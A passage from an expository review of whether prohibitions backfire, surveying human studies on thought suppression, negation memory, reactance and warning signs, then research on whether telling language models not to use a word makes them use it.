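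So the kind of measure predicts the direction of the result at least as well as load does. Wang and colleagues suspect that the measure matters because people who have agreed not to think of something may be reluctant to admit that they did. Alternatively, suppressed thoughts may become easier to trigger without occurring more often. A color-naming delay of a fraction of a second could reflect a thought that the person never becomes conscious of, let alone acts on.

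Purdon (2020), in *Thought Suppression*, is more skeptical of the whole field and finds its results highly inconsistent and heavily influenced by experimental design. Wegner conceded in 2009 that the effects are often small and often appear only under time pressure or some other mental load. People usually manage not to say what they have decided not to say. The theory explains why they sometimes fail, and there is reasonable evidence that load makes failure more likely. But the evidence doesn't support a general rule that suppressing a thought makes it more frequent.

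### How people store a "not"

Ironic process theory assumes that people understand a prohibition but have trouble obeying it. They could also go wrong earlier, by remembering what a message was about but forgetting that it was negative.

Mayo, Schul and Burnstein (2004), in *"I am not guilty" vs "I am innocent"*, compare two accounts of how people store a negated statement. In the fusion model, a listener turns "Jim is not guilty" into "Jim is innocent" and stores that. In the schema-plus-tag model, the listener stores the idea of guilt with a tag marking it as false, and can later lose the tag and remember only the idea of guilt.

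The researchers expected the method people used to depend on whether the negated word had an everyday opposite. "Not warm" can be replaced with "cold", but "adventurous" has no such opposite. They had 224 Israeli students read descriptions such as "Tom is not adventurous" and judge whether various behaviors fitted them. The experiment was in Hebrew, which forms such negatives with a separate word and has no equivalent of the English "un-".

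When a trait had no ready opposite, students were quicker to reject behavior that fit the trait than to accept behavior that fit its negation. Reading that Tom was not adventurous had made them readier to think about adventures. When the trait had a ready opposite, the pattern reversed, and reading "not warm" made them readier to think about coldness.

Five minutes later, the researchers gave a surprise memory test. Students dropped the "not" from 38% of the negated descriptions that had no ready opposite, and from 14% of those that had one. They remembered only 6% of the positive descriptions without a ready opposite as negative, so guessing alone cannot explain the 38%.

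That experiment did not test the trait "guilty", but listeners should have little trouble with "not guilty" if its findings apply, because "innocent" is available. The account fits better with words that have no opposite anyone can name.

Mayo and colleagues also describe an experiment with a proper comparison between denied and unmentioned objects. People watched a video of an apartment and then answered questions about its contents, including questions about objects that had not been there, such as a hat rack. They correctly denied having seen these objects. Twenty minutes later, they were more likely to "recognize" them than other absent objects that nobody had asked about, so naming an object to deny it had made it more familiar.

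However, Mayo, Schul and Rosenthal (2014), in *If you negate, you may forget*, found that repeating information in negated form impaired people's memory of it compared with repeating it in positive form. The two results don't strictly conflict, because a person can forget a detail more easily after denying it and still misremember what remains. But they rule out the idea that the mind simply ignores "not".

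These experiments tested descriptions rather than instructions. If the findings also apply to prohibitions, a prohibition should be safest when it has an obvious positive counterpart. "Don't run" easily becomes "walk", but "Don't mention the divorce" gives the host nothing in particular to say instead. The red Volkswagen example is consistent with this, since it gave students something definite to think about instead of the bear.

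### Reactance

Brehm proposed reactance theory in 1966. *Freedom and Reactance to Autonomy Threat*, a handbook chapter, traces the theory to two assumptions: people believe they are free to do certain things, and when something threatens or removes one of these freedoms, they are often motivated to regain it. The most direct way to regain it is to do the forbidden thing.

The urge should be stronger when the freedom matters more to the person and when the threat to it is more forceful. It competes with the person's reasons to comply, such as fear of a fine or agreement with the rule. So the theory implies that a prohibition will backfire only when it provokes more defiance than it gives people reason to obey.

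Wegner and colleagues concluded that reactance could not explain their white-bear results. They reasoned that if an order not to think of a bear threatens a freedom, so does an order to think of one. Students who had spent five minutes thinking of the bear on command should then have been especially good at avoiding it afterward. Instead, they had 7.3 thoughts of the bear while trying to avoid it, compared with 6.3 for students who suppressed it first. The reasoning is sound, but hardly anyone cares about the freedom to think of white bears, so the experiment was unlikely to arouse much reactance to either order. Wang and colleagues still list reactance as a factor that could inflate the effects of suppression in laboratories, where the instruction comes from an experimenter. In ordinary life, people usually decide for themselves which thoughts to avoid.

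Field researchers have tested for reactance by varying how forceful a sign is. In 1976, Pennebaker and Sanders put signs against graffiti in university restrooms. Some were harshly worded and others polite, and the people named on them differed in authority. The harsh signs attracted more graffiti than the polite ones, and so did signs from a higher authority compared with a lower one, as the theory predicts. The experiment only compared signs with other signs, so it is evidence for choosing polite wording but cannot show that a harsh sign is worse than no sign.

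In *Littering as a Function of Prior Litter*, Reiter and Samuel (1980) compared two signs with no sign on the six levels of a city parking garage, some littered and some clean. One sign threatened a $10 fine, and the other said "Pitch In". They expected the threat to arouse reactance and so work less well than the friendly message. Signs reliably reduced littering, and the friendly message did no better than the threat.

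The effect of the signs also varied from day to day. Reiter and Samuel attributed this to reactance and concluded that it matters whether people have seen a sign before. But they reached this explanation after seeing the results, and their direct prediction about the threatening sign had failed. The overall benefit of the signs is an average across clean and littered floors, so it does not rule out the reversal that Keizer and colleagues reported in a littered alley. It does count against the idea that a threatening sign generally makes people litter more.

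A likely reason the results differ is that few people value the freedom to litter, and most would say they oppose it. Writing on a restroom wall is more often a small act of defiance, and a stern notice from someone in authority gives the writer something to defy. No one has tested this explanation by putting the same harsh and polite wording on signs against both offenses.

### What the explanations predict for a language model

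Ironic rebound could occur in a language model only if some part of the model kept searching for the forbidden word and avoiding that word drew on a resource that can run short. Reactance requires more, since the model would have to treat an act as something it was free to do and have a motive to restore that freedom. Losing the "not" requires only that the model learn or use the name of a thing separately from the word that negates it.

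If a model has something like Wegner's two processes, "Do not mention gulls" should be fairly safe in a short prompt and riskier when the model has a demanding second task, such as describing the harbor in exactly 80 words without using the letter "k". An experiment would need to compare the prohibition with a neutral mention of gulls at both levels of difficulty, because a harder task could make a model repeat more words from its prompt whether or not they were forbidden. Ironic process theory predicts that the second task will increase mentions of gulls more after the prohibition than after the neutral mention. If the increase is the same after both, the word's presence in the prompt is enough to explain it.

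Testing for a rebound would take a longer conversation. A researcher could forbid gulls for several questions, lift the ban and ask for another description of the harbor. The control would be a conversation that mentions gulls neutrally just as often and ends with the same request. On Wegner's 1987 account, a model given a substitute along with the ban, such as "write about the boats", should show a smaller rebound.

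The schema-plus-tag model applies less easily to prompts. The students dropped the "not" because they were working from memory, but a prohibition in a prompt stays there word for word, and the model can use it at every step. The model might still give "not" too little weight. If so, a prohibition without a ready opposite, such as "Do not mention gulls", should fail more often than one with an opposite, such as "Do not be rude" (be polite).

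Training is closer to the students' situation, because the model can no longer read the sentence afterward. If the model retains the topic better than the negation, training it on many sentences of the form "an assistant does not do X" could make it more likely to do X. The risk should also be greater here for acts without an obvious opposite.

Reactance predicts that a forceful prohibition will backfire more than a mild one. "You must never, under any circumstances, mention gulls" should lead a model to mention gulls more often than "Please don't mention gulls", even though both name the birds once. The difference should be larger for things the model would otherwise tend to do, since those are the nearest equivalent of a freedom that a person values. A model could also show this pattern without wanting anything, because it has learned from human writing, in which characters who are told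 not to open a door usually open it, and it may continue the text in the same way.

The clearest way to separate reactance from the other explanations would be to command a behavior instead of forbidding it. If naming gulls makes the model mention them, "You must mention gulls, whatever else you do" should produce at least as many mentions as "Please mention gulls". If the model reacts against pressure, the forceful command should produce fewer.

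## The view that prohibitions usually work

Most prohibitions attract no attention because people obey them. Researchers rarely write about passengers who obey the smoking ban on a plane, but a no-littering sign that seems to increase littering gets into journals and textbooks. A skeptic concludes that the famous cases are a poor guide to how often prohibitions backfire.

The skeptic can also point out that the explicit prohibition worked best of the four signs at the Petrified Forest and again on the sequoia trails. In many supposed backfires, people merely failed to comply, or the study compared one message with another, as with the harsh and polite restroom signs.

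Claims of backfire sometimes go further than the experiments behind them. In Norwegian SciTech News' *Ecolabels alone don't work* (2018), the psychologist Isabel Richter says that asking people not to choose endangered tuna will just make them want tuna. The experiments she and two colleagues report in *A Social Norms Intervention Going Wrong* (Richter, Thøgersen and Klöckner, 2018) included no such request.

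The closest they came was a laboratory test in which 295 Austrians filled in forms next to a small picture and then shopped in a virtual supermarket. Four of the pictures showed a fish, one of them with the words "Seafood contains pollutants!" People whose picture showed a fish bought 1.21 seafood items on average, compared with 0.63 for those whose picture showed a palm tree. This supports the view that naming a thing makes it more likely. But the warning didn't forbid anything, and when the researchers compared each picture separately with the palm tree, only the fish without text had a significant effect. With about 33 people per picture, the test was too small to show whether the warning raised or lowered purchases, and most participants couldn't remember the text.

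### Averages across many studies

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, so a few memorable cases have less influence on its conclusion. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues, 2025) combined 89 randomized studies with 85,759 participants. The messages told people what others do or approve of in matters of health. A typical British example is "Book your NHS health check. 6 million people have already attended."

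On average, the messages improved behavior by 0.1 standard deviations, enough to raise the share of people doing something from 50% to about 54%. Even this small effect disappeared when the researchers corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor studies that find an effect.

The paper also lists every study's result. Eighteen of the 89 effects are negative, meaning they point toward a backfire, but only three are significantly so, and chance would produce about two if the messages had no effect. All three come from studies whose control group received some other material. In the 29 comparisons with people who received no intervention, no effect is significantly negative. The count is rough because some comparisons share a control group, but it gives no sign that these messages often do harm.

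Most of these messages described healthy behavior as common, and none were prohibitions. They are still relevant to the claim that a prohibition signals that people break the rule. If announcing that six million people have done something barely changes behavior, the weaker hint in "No littering" that some people litter should usually change it even less. Cialdini and colleagues could dispute this because they expect negative information to carry more weight than positive information.

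Sarah Flecke, one of the reviewers, also cautions in the University of Innsbruck's *Health Campaigns* that only ten of the studies checked whether people's beliefs about the norm were wrong to begin with. Someone who already knows that most people attend health checks learns nothing from a message saying so, so a zero effect in such cases doesn't show that beliefs about others are unimportant.

Moral reminders are closer to prohibitions, because they draw attention to right and wrong. A meta-analysis of more than 400 studies from psychology, sociology, management and economics found that they work, with an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, enough to raise the rate of a behavior from 50% to about 59%. But 12% of the studies found significant backfiring. If reminders had no effect, chance would produce that result in only about 2.5% of studies, so some of these backfires are probably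 real. Reminders of injunctive norms were also more likely to backfire than other kinds. This counts against the skeptic's view, because a prohibition conveys an injunctive norm.

A second, more reassuring meta-analysis by Sylvia Xu and colleagues found a small positive average effect and no condition in which moral appeals did harm, according to the University of Groningen's *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact, especially when combined with social norms* (2026). The two results are compatible because Xu's team looked at averages for whole categories of appeal, and a category with a positive average can still include studies in which appeals backfired. Appeals worked better when they stressed what was wrong with not complying. Pushy language weakened them, as reactance theory predicts, but did not make the average effect negative.

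Both averages may be too high if published studies exaggerate effects. In one of the best-known experiments on moral reminders, people could cheat by overstating how many number puzzles they had solved. Some had first tried to recall the Ten Commandments, most of which are prohibitions, including one against bearing false witness. They claimed 1.45 fewer puzzles than those given a neutral task, an effect of 0.48 standard deviations. Verschuere and colleagues (2018) coordinated 25 repetitions of the experiment with 5,786 participants. In the main analysis, which used 19 of the repetitions, people who had tried to recall the commandments claimed 0.11 more puzzles than the others, a difference that chance could easily produce.

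### From the average to a single prohibition

An average effect of 0.24 is the middle of a range of results. Suppose, for illustration, that the true effects of moral reminders in different settings follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.3. About one reminder in five would then do harm. Hundreds more studies would make the average more precise, but they wouldn't change the share of reminders that do harm.

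An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. In the electricity study by Schultz and colleagues, heavy users cut back after learning the average use, while light users used more. In a neighborhood with equal numbers of both, the average change would be a saving of about 0.17 kilowatt-hours a day per household, and a researcher who looked only at that figure would miss the increase among light users. Kuang, Delea and colleagues (2020) planned a systematic review of this risk, that people who already behave well will behave worse when they learn what others do, in *Do descriptive norms messaging interventions backfire?*

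A prohibition could likewise reduce a behavior overall while provoking some people into it. If a no-graffiti sign deterred ten people and provoked one, it would not count as a backfire, even though that person's defiance would be real. Whether to put up the sign depends on its overall effect, but the provoked person's reaction might be a reason to word the next sign differently.

Based on the averages, someone deciding whether to post a rule can reasonably start by expecting a small benefit or none, rather than harm. How far to adjust that expectation depends on the audience and on what the message implies about other people.

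### Whose behavior the message describes

The park experiments suggest forbidding the act without mentioning how many people do it. *DANGER! NO HIKING! Risky hiking decisions, framing of normative warning messages* (Kortenkamp, Moore and colleagues, 2021) reports an exception. In this study, 198 students who had recently been hiking imagined four dangerous situations, such as a viewpoint near a cliff edge or a trail with bison beside it. Each student saw a different kind of warning sign for each situation and rated from 1 to 9 how likely they were to go ahead.

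Signs about past hikers produced lower ratings than signs giving instructions (4.25 against 4.59), as did negative wording compared with positive wording (4.23 against 4.61). The most effective sign was therefore the negative description of past hikers, the type that had done worst in both parks. But in this study, that sign said many people had been hurt by ignoring the danger. Unlike thieves at the Petrified Forest, who get a piece of wood, these rule-breakers were injured, so their example gave readers a reason not to follow it.

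The finding is less secure than the p-values of .01 and .003 suggest. The signs by themselves explained almost none of the variation in the ratings. Their effects were significant in an analysis that adjusted for students' beliefs about the danger, measured after they had read the signs. Since the wording changed some of those beliefs, adjusting for them can distort the estimate. The study also had no condition without a sign, and it recorded only what students said they would do.

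Those beliefs predicted the ratings far better than the signs did. Students were more willing to go ahead if they thought the risk was exaggerated or considered themselves "the sort of person who could hike this trail" unharmed. A student with the second belief can accept that other hikers got hurt and still not feel at risk.

In *Descriptive norms can “backfire” in hyper-polarized contexts*, Rand and Yoeli (2024) varied which group the norm described. They asked 1,583 supporters of Joe Biden how often they planned to wear masks indoors during the COVID-19 pandemic. Before answering, some read that nine out of ten Trump supporters in a survey said they would never wear one. Others read the same about Biden supporters or about Americans. A control group read only the question, which served as a neutral mention because it named masks.

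Learning about the Trump supporters made people plan to wear masks more often, by 0.16 standard deviations. The effect was 0.18 in a second experiment with 990 people and 0.22 in a third with 1,088, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, all three experiments measured intentions rather than actual mask wearing. The statements about Biden supporters and Americans made no detectable difference. If people copy what they believe to be common, both statements should have reduced mask wearing. Rand and Yoeli suggest that participants already knew how people like them behaved, or didn't believe the figures.

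The third experiment also examined why the figure about Trump supporters had this effect. In the control group, 30.6% of participants expected people close to them or other Biden supporters to think badly of them for not wearing a mask, compared with 40.8% of those who had read about Trump supporters. Readers had apparently inferred from one group's behavior what their own group disapproved of. This expectation statistically accounted for about 44% of the effect, although such an analysis cannot prove that it caused the change.

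Disliking the group described isn't enough to reverse the effect. In a fourth experiment, Biden supporters who could earn money by lying about coin flips cheated more if they had learned that many Trump supporters cheated. Lying about a coin has nothing to do with party, so learning about opponents' cheating had the same effect as learning about anyone else's. *Descriptive norms caused increases in mask wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports the ordinary pattern for masks too, linking low mask wearing among local people to less mask wearing by individuals later.

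The supermarket study by Richter and colleagues is harder to reconcile with this view. They put fish-shaped signs on freezers in supermarkets in Trondheim, Norway, and Würzburg, Germany. Every sign explained a label for sustainable seafood, and seven of the eight versions added the percentage of the shop's customers who had supposedly chosen labeled seafood the day before, from 4% to 91%. The researchers deliberately chose this group because it was close to the reader. In Germany, labeled seafood's share of sales nevertheless fell.

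Much of this fall is easy to explain. It was significant only for the signs with figures below 50%, which showed shoppers that most customers had chosen something else. The drop for signs reporting a majority was just short of significance, and it is the only evidence that praise for a popular choice put people off. None of the eight signs had a significant effect when analyzed separately. The labeled share fell, but seafood sales rose by 42% across the two countries while the signs were up.

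Richter and colleagues suspect that German shoppers felt pressured and reacted against the message. They didn't interview anyone, so they have no direct evidence of this. Regular customers may also have seen 4% one day and 91% another, and stopped believing the signs.

In these studies, the effect of describing other people's behavior depended on who those people were and whether readers saw them as a model, a warning or an opposing side. Only Rand and Yoeli tested this by changing the group and keeping the rest of the message the same. A closer group does not always have more influence. In *Unpacking Dynamic Norms*, a meta-analysis of messages about how environmental behavior is changing, Reintgen Kamphuisen, Bouman and van der Werff found that descriptions of people in general worked better than descriptions of specific groups.

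A bare prohibition such as "No littering" doesn't specify a group, so readers can picture neighbors, tourists or teenagers littering, and may react differently to each. A sign that reads "Tourists, please don't litter" could make locals more careful, if they would hate to be taken for tourists, and tourists less careful. None of these experiments tested a prohibition this way.

### The skeptic's argument about language models

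For language models, the skeptic's case begins with how developers train them. After pretraining, developers teach a model to follow instructions by showing it examples of compliance and rewarding answers that do what the user asked. "Do not mention gulls" is an instruction like any other, so a model that gets better at following instructions should get better at obeying prohibitions.

Language models can also practice many prohibitions easily. A short program can check whether an answer contains the word "gull", so developers can create thousands of such exercises and score them automatically. People who read signs get no comparable training; the cyclists in Groningen, for example, weren't scored each time they dropped a flyer or took it home.

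The skeptic can accept that naming a thing makes a model more likely to mention it. In the invented gull example, naming the birds raised the chance of a mention by eight percentage points, and forbidding them lowered it by four. Better training should make that reduction larger. At eight points the prohibition would have no net effect, and above eight it would work. The skeptic therefore expects backfires to be most common in older and weaker models and to become rarer with each generation.

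This argument depends on training that resembles what users ask for. A program can count mentions of gulls in an answer more easily than it can tell whether the answer is condescending, so a model may learn to obey the rules that are easy to score without getting much better at the others. The argument also does not apply to prohibitions in pretraining text, which a model learns to imitate rather than obey.

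## Does telling a model not to use a word make the word more likely?

On average, telling a language model not to use a word makes the word much less likely. The main exceptions are words the model would hardly ever have used otherwise, since the prohibition can introduce the idea. The most detailed evidence for both points comes from one fairly small model.

Rana tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,500 prompts that each had one expected answer. For example, "The largest planet in our solar system is ___" calls for "Jupiter", and "Don't count your chickens before they ___" calls for "hatch". The model had to answer each prompt in a single word, both with and without an instruction not to use the expected word. Rana sampled 16 answers per prompt with that instruction, for a total of 40,000.

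### Semantic pressure

Rana calls P₀, the word's probability without the ban, "semantic pressure". It measures how strong a tendency the ban has to overcome. Rana calculates both P₀ and P₁, the word's probability with the ban, by adding up the probabilities of the word's different spellings, such as "Jupiter" and "JUPITER".

The higher the pressure, the more often the forbidden word appeared in spite of the ban:

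| Semantic pressure (P₀) | Prompts | Answers containing the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

Rana fitted a curve to these results:

$$p = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here p is the chance that an answer contains the forbidden word despite the ban, and σ is a function that converts any number to a number between 0 and 1. The curve gives a p of 5% when P₀ is 0 and 45% when P₀ is 1.

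The violation rates in the table need to be compared with the rates without the ban to tell whether bans backfire more at high pressure. In the top group, the word had a probability of at least 80% without the ban, so 44% is a large reduction. Across all 2,500 prompts, the forbidden word appeared in about 23% of answers. The average without the ban would be 39% even if every prompt had the lowest P₀ in its group.

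The curve also suggests that a ban reduces the use of a word only when P₀ is above about 6%, the point where p equals P₀. Below that, the ban makes the word more likely. On the curve, a word with a 1% chance of appearing rises to about 5% once the prompt forbids it. The exact crossing point isn't reliable, because Rana fitted the curve to the whole range of pressures and single prompts vary widely around it.

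### Words the model was unlikely to use

The changes in probability point the same way. In the top group, the ban lowered the word's probability by about 0.56 on average. In the bottom group the average hardly changed, but it combines two very different results. In 62 prompts, the forbidden word was the model's preferred answer under the ban, and in these the ban had raised its probability by an average of 0.41. In the other 942, the probability fell by an average of 0.02. Together they give

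$$\frac{62 \times 0.41 - 942 \times 0.02}{1{,}004} \approx +0.007$$

For words that the model was unlikely to use, the ban did not make them less likely on average, and in about one prompt in 16 it turned an unlikely word into the model's answer. Sorting prompts by outcome exaggerates the contrast, because a prompt can be among the 62 only if the word ended up with a high probability. The rises are still real, because Rana computed both probabilities directly instead of estimating them from samples, and the numerical error was typically about 0.003.

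The ban raised the word's probability in 410 of the 2,500 prompts, or about 16%. Many of these rises may be trivial, since the count includes rises of any size, and the model still obeyed the ban in 240 of the 410. Large rises are possible only at low pressure, because a word that starts at a probability of 0.9 can gain at most 0.1.

The large rises probably occur because the ban reveals the answer. A person who can't finish the proverb about chickens learns the missing word from an instruction not to use "hatch". Similarly, a model with no good candidate of its own can get one from the prompt. If this explanation is right, a neutral mention of "hatch" should raise the word's probability at least as much, but Rana did not test this.

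The one-word format also makes these prompts an unusually hard test. Someone who asks for the largest planet and forbids "Jupiter" leaves the model with no good answer. In ordinary use, a person who bans a word usually wants a text that can be written without it.

### What happens inside the model

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, and each layer computes a long list of numbers for every position in the text. To find out where the ban takes effect, Rana ran prompts with the ban, replaced the numbers at one layer with those from the plain prompt, and checked how the word's probability changed. Rana replaced only the numbers at the final position, from which the model produces its answer.

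Swaps in layers 0 to 17 made almost no difference, because later layers could still pick up the ban from its own place in the prompt. In layers closer to the end, the effect depended on whether the model had obeyed. When it had, restoring the plain prompt's numbers raised the forbidden word's probability, by 0.38 at the last layer. The same swap lowered the probability by up to 0.15 when the model had disobeyed. In these failures, the ban had, on average, shifted the late layers further toward the forbidden word than the plain prompt did.

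Two details limit what this experiment adds. Swapping the numbers at the last layer produces the model's answer to the plain prompt, so the change there is just P₀ minus P₁. Rana also chose the 250 prompts for this test to cover all levels of pressure equally, so low-pressure prompts, where bans backfire most, made up a fifth of the test's failures but only a tenth of failures in the full set. In the full set, the ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures. In 40% it lowered the probability by more than 0.1 but not by enough, and in the remaining third it made little difference.

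In the last layer, the feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, raised the expected word's raw score, while attention, which brings in information from the rest of the text, lowered it. On high-pressure prompts with the ban, the feed-forward network added 12.4 points in failures and 9.7 in successes, and attention subtracted 0.8 and 1.2. Without the ban, these contributions were nearly identical for the two groups of prompts. So in a typical high-pressure failure, the model seems to give its ordinary answer because the ban did too little to stop it.

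In the first version of the paper, Rana attributed 87.5% of violations to priming, meaning that mentioning the word had activated it. The evidence was that the model's attention components gave more weight to the forbidden word than to the words "do not". For the corrected version, Rana checked how often the same pattern occurs when the model obeys. It appeared in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes, so it cannot explain why some bans fail. Rana now counts a failure as priming only if the ban raised the word's probability. Such a rise occurred in 27% of failures and 13% of successes.

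Rana also corrected several programming errors and reran every experiment. The original measure of pressure added up overlapping spellings, and the original prompts lacked the formatting that marks a user's message. The new results still showed a link between pressure and violations, with the slope of the fitted curve rising from 2.27 to 2.76, but they no longer supported the main explanation for it.

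### Distracting text and the white bear

Mann and colleagues looked for ironic rebound in nine models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. They used 5,000 prompts like "Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep." They followed each ban with up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text, which was related to the topic, bland filler, or a repetition of what the prompt had already covered. They then measured the probability that the forbidden word would come next.

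They concluded that models do show ironic rebound, because the forbidden word was far more probable soon after the ban than after a long distraction. If ℓ ranks the distractions from shortest (0) to longest (1), their main measure is

$$\Delta(\ell) = \log_2 p(\text{word} \mid \ell) \;-\; \text{mean of } \log_2 p(\text{word}) \text{ where } \ell \ge 0.95$$

Each unit of Δ means the word's probability doubles. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with repetitive text, Δ peaked at 5.9, so the word was about 60 times as probable as after the longest distractions.

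The comparison assumes that the ban has worn off by the end of a long distraction, leaving the word at its natural probability. But the ban is still in the prompt, and 1,024 tokens is only a page or two of text. Language models also tend to repeat recent words, and a longer distraction makes the mention of the word less recent, so "I saw some sheep" might produce the same decline in the word's probability as "Do not mention sheep".

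Mann and colleagues also define a suppression score that would answer this question. It is the logarithm of the word's probability without the ban minus the logarithm of its probability with the ban, with distracting text of the same length in both cases. A negative score would mean that the ban had made the word more likely. They built the matching prompts without a ban but report no scores, so their results don't show whether the ban backfired.

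The same gap affects their search for the parts of the model responsible. They switched off Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attention heads, the small units that make up its attention components, one at a time. About 27% of the heads raised the forbidden word's probability and 30% lowered it. The heads that raised it most were in the middle layers. Heads that copy any recently mentioned word, forbidden or not, would produce the same result.

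The researchers call the distracting text cognitive load, after the mental load in ironic process theory, but the resemblance is weak. Holding a long number in memory leaves a person less attention for avoiding a thought, while a language model that has read an extra page has no less computation available for its next word. The results are also the opposite of what the theory predicts, which is that load will bring the forbidden thought back. In 26 of the 27 combinations of model and distraction, the word's extra probability had halved before the distraction reached a quarter of the way up the range.

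Not letting the model reason before it answers would be a closer match, because it resembles the time pressure in some of the human experiments.

### From GPT-3 to recent models

Some of the best-known evidence that language models can't handle "not" comes from models now several generations old. In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) gave GPT-3 and other models nine sets of questions in two versions, one asking for the correct answer and the other for an incorrect one. Larger models did better on the ordinary version and worse on the negated one. Averaged over the two, every size of GPT-3 scored about 50%, and the best method the researchers tried scored 31 percentage points below a group of three 13-year-olds.

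A model that ignores the negation altogether averages 50%. If it always picks the correct answer, it scores 100% when asked for the correct answer and 0% when asked for an incorrect one. As models grew, they became better at finding the correct answer and kept giving it even when asked for an incorrect one. They failed to follow the instruction, but the instruction didn't backfire, and the prompts didn't forbid any particular word.

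Later models still have some trouble with negation. Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, found that models were poor at spotting false content in negated text and often made inconsistent judgments. But a model can be bad at judging negated statements and still leave out a word on request.

Recent models seem to be getting better at leaving things out. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) includes a task of writing without a particular letter, and it sorts 5,267 failures by 15 models by how they happened. GPT-5.2 failed 493 times and the newer GPT-5.5 failed 58 times. Claude 4.6 Opus failed 189 times and Claude 4.7 Opus failed 146 times. These counts show progress only if every model had the same number of attempts.

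Some of the failures could not have happened without the rule. In 46 of its 146 failures, Claude 4.7 Opus used the forbidden letter while restating the rule. In 50 of its 58 failures, GPT-5.5 used the letter while explaining that the task was impossible. But ordinary text of any length contains most letters of the alphabet, so without the rule the violation rate for a common letter would have been close to 100%. These failures therefore don't mean that the rule backfired.

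The party game Taboo allows a direct comparison between forbidding words and not mentioning them. A player has to describe a word so that others can guess it, without using five related words printed on the card. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave 194 Italian cards to two models with public weights, Google's Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. One prompt asked for a description without mentioning that any words were off limits. The other listed the forbidden words and also ruled out words with the same root.

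The prohibition worked well. Only 34% of Gemma's descriptions happened to follow the rules without it, compared with 91% when it was included. For gpt-oss-20b answering immediately, the prohibition raised the figure from 25% to 72%. The same model reached 97% when it could write out its reasoning first.

These results agree with Rana's for high-pressure words. The makers of Taboo forbid the words that come most readily to mind, and without a ban, about two-thirds or more of the models' descriptions broke the rules. So the game shows that forbidding words can suppress ones the model was likely to use, but it gives little information about words the model would have left out anyway.

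The gain from reasoning fits the idea that a ban fails more often when a model has no chance to check its answer. But Candussio and colleagues applied a penalty for repeating words only in the reasoning condition, to stop the model from getting stuck in loops. In widely used software, this kind of penalty also covers words in the prompt, including the forbidden ones. It could therefore explain part of the improvement, especially why the reasoning model never used a forbidden word exactly as the card gave it.

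Ramnauth and Scassellati tested a wider range of forbidden concepts, including knives, passwords and white bears. With no message, Llama-3.1-8B mentioned the concept in 10.0% of its outputs. They report a rate of zero with the ban, but only because they excluded every output that broke it. The no-message condition had 408 outputs and the ban condition had 375. Even if all 33 missing outputs had mentioned the concept, the rate with the ban would have been 8.1%, still below the 10.0% without it.

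They argue that the forbidden concept still leaks into the text. A model told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care. The outputs' similarity in meaning to the forbidden concept averaged 0.275 with no message and 0.284 with the ban. However, a ban on something unrelated, such as flowers, raised the average more, to 0.299. Most or all of the small increase could therefore come from adding any "do not" sentence to the prompt.

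The concept also left a trace inside the model. Ramnauth and Scassellati trained a simple classifier to detect each concept from the model's internal numbers. Its scores were generally highest when the prompt asked for the concept, somewhat lower when the prompt forbade it, and much lower when the prompt didn't mention it. In a related test with 50 words, *Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs* found that when the prompt told the model not to think of a word, the word's internal trace stayed close to its usual level, though often slightly above it. Neither result shows that the trace makes the model more likely to say the word, because the model would also need a record of the word to avoid it on purpose.

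### Positive wording

If naming a word can make a model more likely to use it, the obvious remedy is to leave the word out of the prompt. Rana recommends describing what the model should do instead, or forbidding a whole category, such as cities rather than "Paris", but did not test either approach.

The best test of positive wording concerns answer length. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words and phrased the requirement in different ways. Across 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, answers had the required length 49.5% of the time after the positive request and 39.0% after "Do not use more or fewer than N words." Replacing "Do not" with "Never" gave 40.8%, so more forceful wording did not lower the success rate further.

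The researchers then checked whether the negation was really to blame, by adding two more positive versions and comparing results for nine of the models:

| Wording | Answers of exactly the right length |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 54.9% |
| "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words" | 48.2% |
| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" | 36.7% |
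| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 33.8% |

Moving the number to the end of a positive sentence hurt performance almost as much as the "avoid" wording. In the larger group of models, the double negative "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" did as well as the plain request, at 50.1%. Positive wording may therefore work better largely because it is short and direct. None of these versions names an unwanted word, so the experiment provides no evidence about priming. It is also unlikely that any of them backfired, since few answers would have exactly eight words without a request for that length.

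Rewriting a prohibition can also introduce new mistakes. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026), a robot-control model that had learned only from positive commands correctly followed 2.6% of negated ones. When a language model first rewrote the commands in positive form, success rose to 55.7%. Training the robot's model to understand negation, using its existing examples, raised success to 88.5%. The rewriting also reduced success on commands that were already positive, from about 93% to 72%, which suggests that the rewriter garbled some of them.

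A rule's difficulty may depend less on its wording than on what the model would otherwise do. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that models followed more than 99% of coding rules that matched their usual habits, but compliance was about 9 percentage points lower for rules that went against those habits. Changing the format of the rules made no difference. The paper suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y", but it does not directly test rewording. Its main result is closer to Rana's finding about pressure, because rules were harder to follow when they opposed the model's existing inclinations.

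### Describing or blocking the word

Ramnauth and Scassellati came close to testing a ban that avoids the word itself. One version of their prompt forbade any mention of "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" instead of naming the white bear. This condition was missing 28 outputs, compared with 33 for the ban that used the name. Even if every missing output had broken the rule, the rates would be similar, at 6.9% and 8.1%. The description also raised similarity to the forbidden concept by about the same small amount as the name did. For this model, describing the bear instead of naming it seems not to have helped.

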